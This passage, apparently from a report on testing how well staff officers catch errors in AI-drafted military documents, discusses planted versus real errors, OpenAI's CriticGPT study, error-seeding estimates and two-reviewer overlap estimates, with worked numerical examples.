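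Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that the correlation between catching mutants and catching real bugs came largely from the size of the test suites. Larger suites catch more of both, and among suites of equal size the correlation was weak. But the suites that caught the most mutants still caught significantly more real bugs than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Reading time could have the same effect in a staff study. Officers who spend longer on a draft will probably catch more planted errors and more real ones, so the two rates could rise together even if catching each kind takes quite different skills. Researchers should compare officers who spent similar amounts of time.

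Faults that people write by hand may be less representative than faults a program generates. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche concluded that software faults generated by a program behaved much like real ones, while hand-written faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Experimenters write most planted staff errors by hand and then discard those that a pilot group finds too easy, which could also make the remaining errors harder to detect than real ones. The ship report suggests that the opposite bias is also possible, since a false conclusion from secret sources is harder to catch than almost anything an experimenter could fairly plant.

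Fatigue, trust in a tool and suspicion of a trick don't affect automated tests, so these studies are mainly evidence about which errors to plant. The closest evidence on people comes from airport security, where screeners who caught more of the threat images projected into X-ray scans also caught more of the real items that auditors carried through, though the two detection rates differed.

### Inserted and natural bugs at OpenAI

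In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers used this material to train a model, CriticGPT, to write code reviews that point out bugs, then tested it on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

On code with natural errors, evaluators preferred the models' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of that data was not code. Practice on inserted bugs therefore seems to have carried over to natural errors, at least for a model. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, but teams of a person and a model invented fewer bugs than the model alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

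The natural bugs in the test were ones a human reviewer had already caught, so the set left out bugs that nobody had caught. OpenAI also acknowledged that the work focused on mistakes a reviewer can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes may be spread over many parts of an answer. A wrong fuel rate that affects five claims is a small example.

Later work has tried to make artificial bugs more realistic. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to add a feature to an existing program and kept the cases in which an agent broke something by accident. They judged these bugs closer to the pattern of human edits than bugs inserted on purpose, and found that the accidental bugs made better training data. An experimenter could do the same with staff work by having the AI tool draft a logistics estimate from a long packet that includes an outdated annex and several irrelevant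 files, then keeping whatever errors it made. Finding those errors takes longer than planting one, because someone has to check every claim.

### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

Planted errors can also help a headquarters estimate how many real errors remain in a document. The method, called error seeding, goes back to Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM who proposed it for software in the early 1970s. Reviewers look for errors without knowing which ones someone planted. If they catch planted and real errors at the same rate, then:

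planted errors found / planted errors in total = real errors found / real errors in total

Rearranging gives the estimate:

real errors in total = real errors found × planted errors in total / planted errors found

Suppose a staff plants 20 errors in a long operation order. Reviewers find 12 of them and 9 real errors. The estimate is 9 × 20 / 12, or 15 real errors, of which 6 have not been found.

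The calculation assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the real errors because they caught 60% of the planted ones. If they catch only 30% of the real errors, then the 9 they found are part of a total of 9 / 0.3 = 30, and 21 remain. The reviewers' results can't show which rate is right, because in both cases they found 12 planted errors and 9 others.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. With 12 of 20 planted errors found, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 39% to 78%. Even if reviewers catch planted and real errors equally well, the estimated total could be anywhere from about 12 to 23 real errors, before allowing for chance in how many real errors they found (9).

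Someone also has to confirm that the 9 are real errors. If 3 are false alarms, the estimate falls to 6 × 20 / 12, or 10. The staff should also decide beforehand whether to count wrong claims or separate mistakes. If 5 of the 9 come from one wrong fuel rate, the reviewers have found 9 wrong claims but only 5 separate mistakes.

A staff can also estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by having two people review the document separately. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking those they catch and checking how many turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds 8 real errors, the other finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimate is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12 errors, compared with the 10 they found between them.

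Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble real ones, but it assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. Both will probably find the obvious errors and miss the hard ones, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. If both reviewers find the same 8 easy errors and nothing else, the estimate is 8, and any number of hard errors could remain. Two officers who check a draft against the same outdated annex would have this problem.

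### Replaying logged errors

Showing officers real errors is a more direct way to learn how often they catch them. The experimenter runs the tool on real or realistic tasks, saves every output, and has experts check the claims against the best evidence available, including information that arrived later. The confirmed errors then go into frozen drafts with their source papers, just as planted ones would. The experimenter still has to check that participants could have caught each error, and to prepare a clean version of the draft in which only that error is corrected.

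The log has to be large. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 claims, experts would have to check about 50,000 claims to find 50 errors. At two minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. They could save time by checking only claims on which two AI models disagree, but they would miss the errors that the models share. Starting from mistakes that users have reported would take even less time, but the log would then include only errors that somebody had noticed, as with OpenAI's natural bugs.

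To replay the ship report, an experimenter would have to obtain the manifest and the intercepts, clear them for use or write unclassified equivalents, and learn what the ship was carrying. The experimenter would also have to change the names and the setting, because many officers will have read the story, and an officer who recognised it would reject the conclusion without checking anything. The more the experimenter rewrites, the less certain it is that the replay is as difficult as the original.

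A replayed log also becomes outdated when the tool changes. Replaying it tests how officers handle the mistakes of the version that produced it, and a newer version may no longer make many of them. Planted errors become outdated too, but an experimenter can write new ones in a day.

### Mixing planted and real errors

Replayed errors are expensive and planted ones may be unrepresentative, so a study can use a few replayed errors to check a larger set of planted ones. Each officer would review drafts that contain both kinds, in the same format and with the same number of clean items. The people scoring the officers' comments would not know which errors were replayed. Researchers would then divide the detection rate for replayed errors by the rate for planted errors.

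Suppose 60 officers each review one planted error and one replayed error. They catch 36 of the planted errors (60%) and 18 of the replayed ones (30%), a ratio of 0.5. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.32 to 0.78. For the operation order in which reviewers found 9 real errors and 60% of the planted ones, the ratio gives an estimate of 30 real errors, with a range of about 19 to 46. The range is wide, but all of it is above the 15 that the simple formula gives.

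The ratio between detection rates for replayed and planted errors may differ by type of error. Officers might catch a replayed wrong grid reference as often as a planted one, because they can check both against a map, but catch wrong conclusions that a real model drew from several sources much less often than planted ones. A study can include only a few replayed errors, so it would make sense to use them for these conclusions and for omissions, where an experimenter's guess about what a model gets wrong is least reliable.
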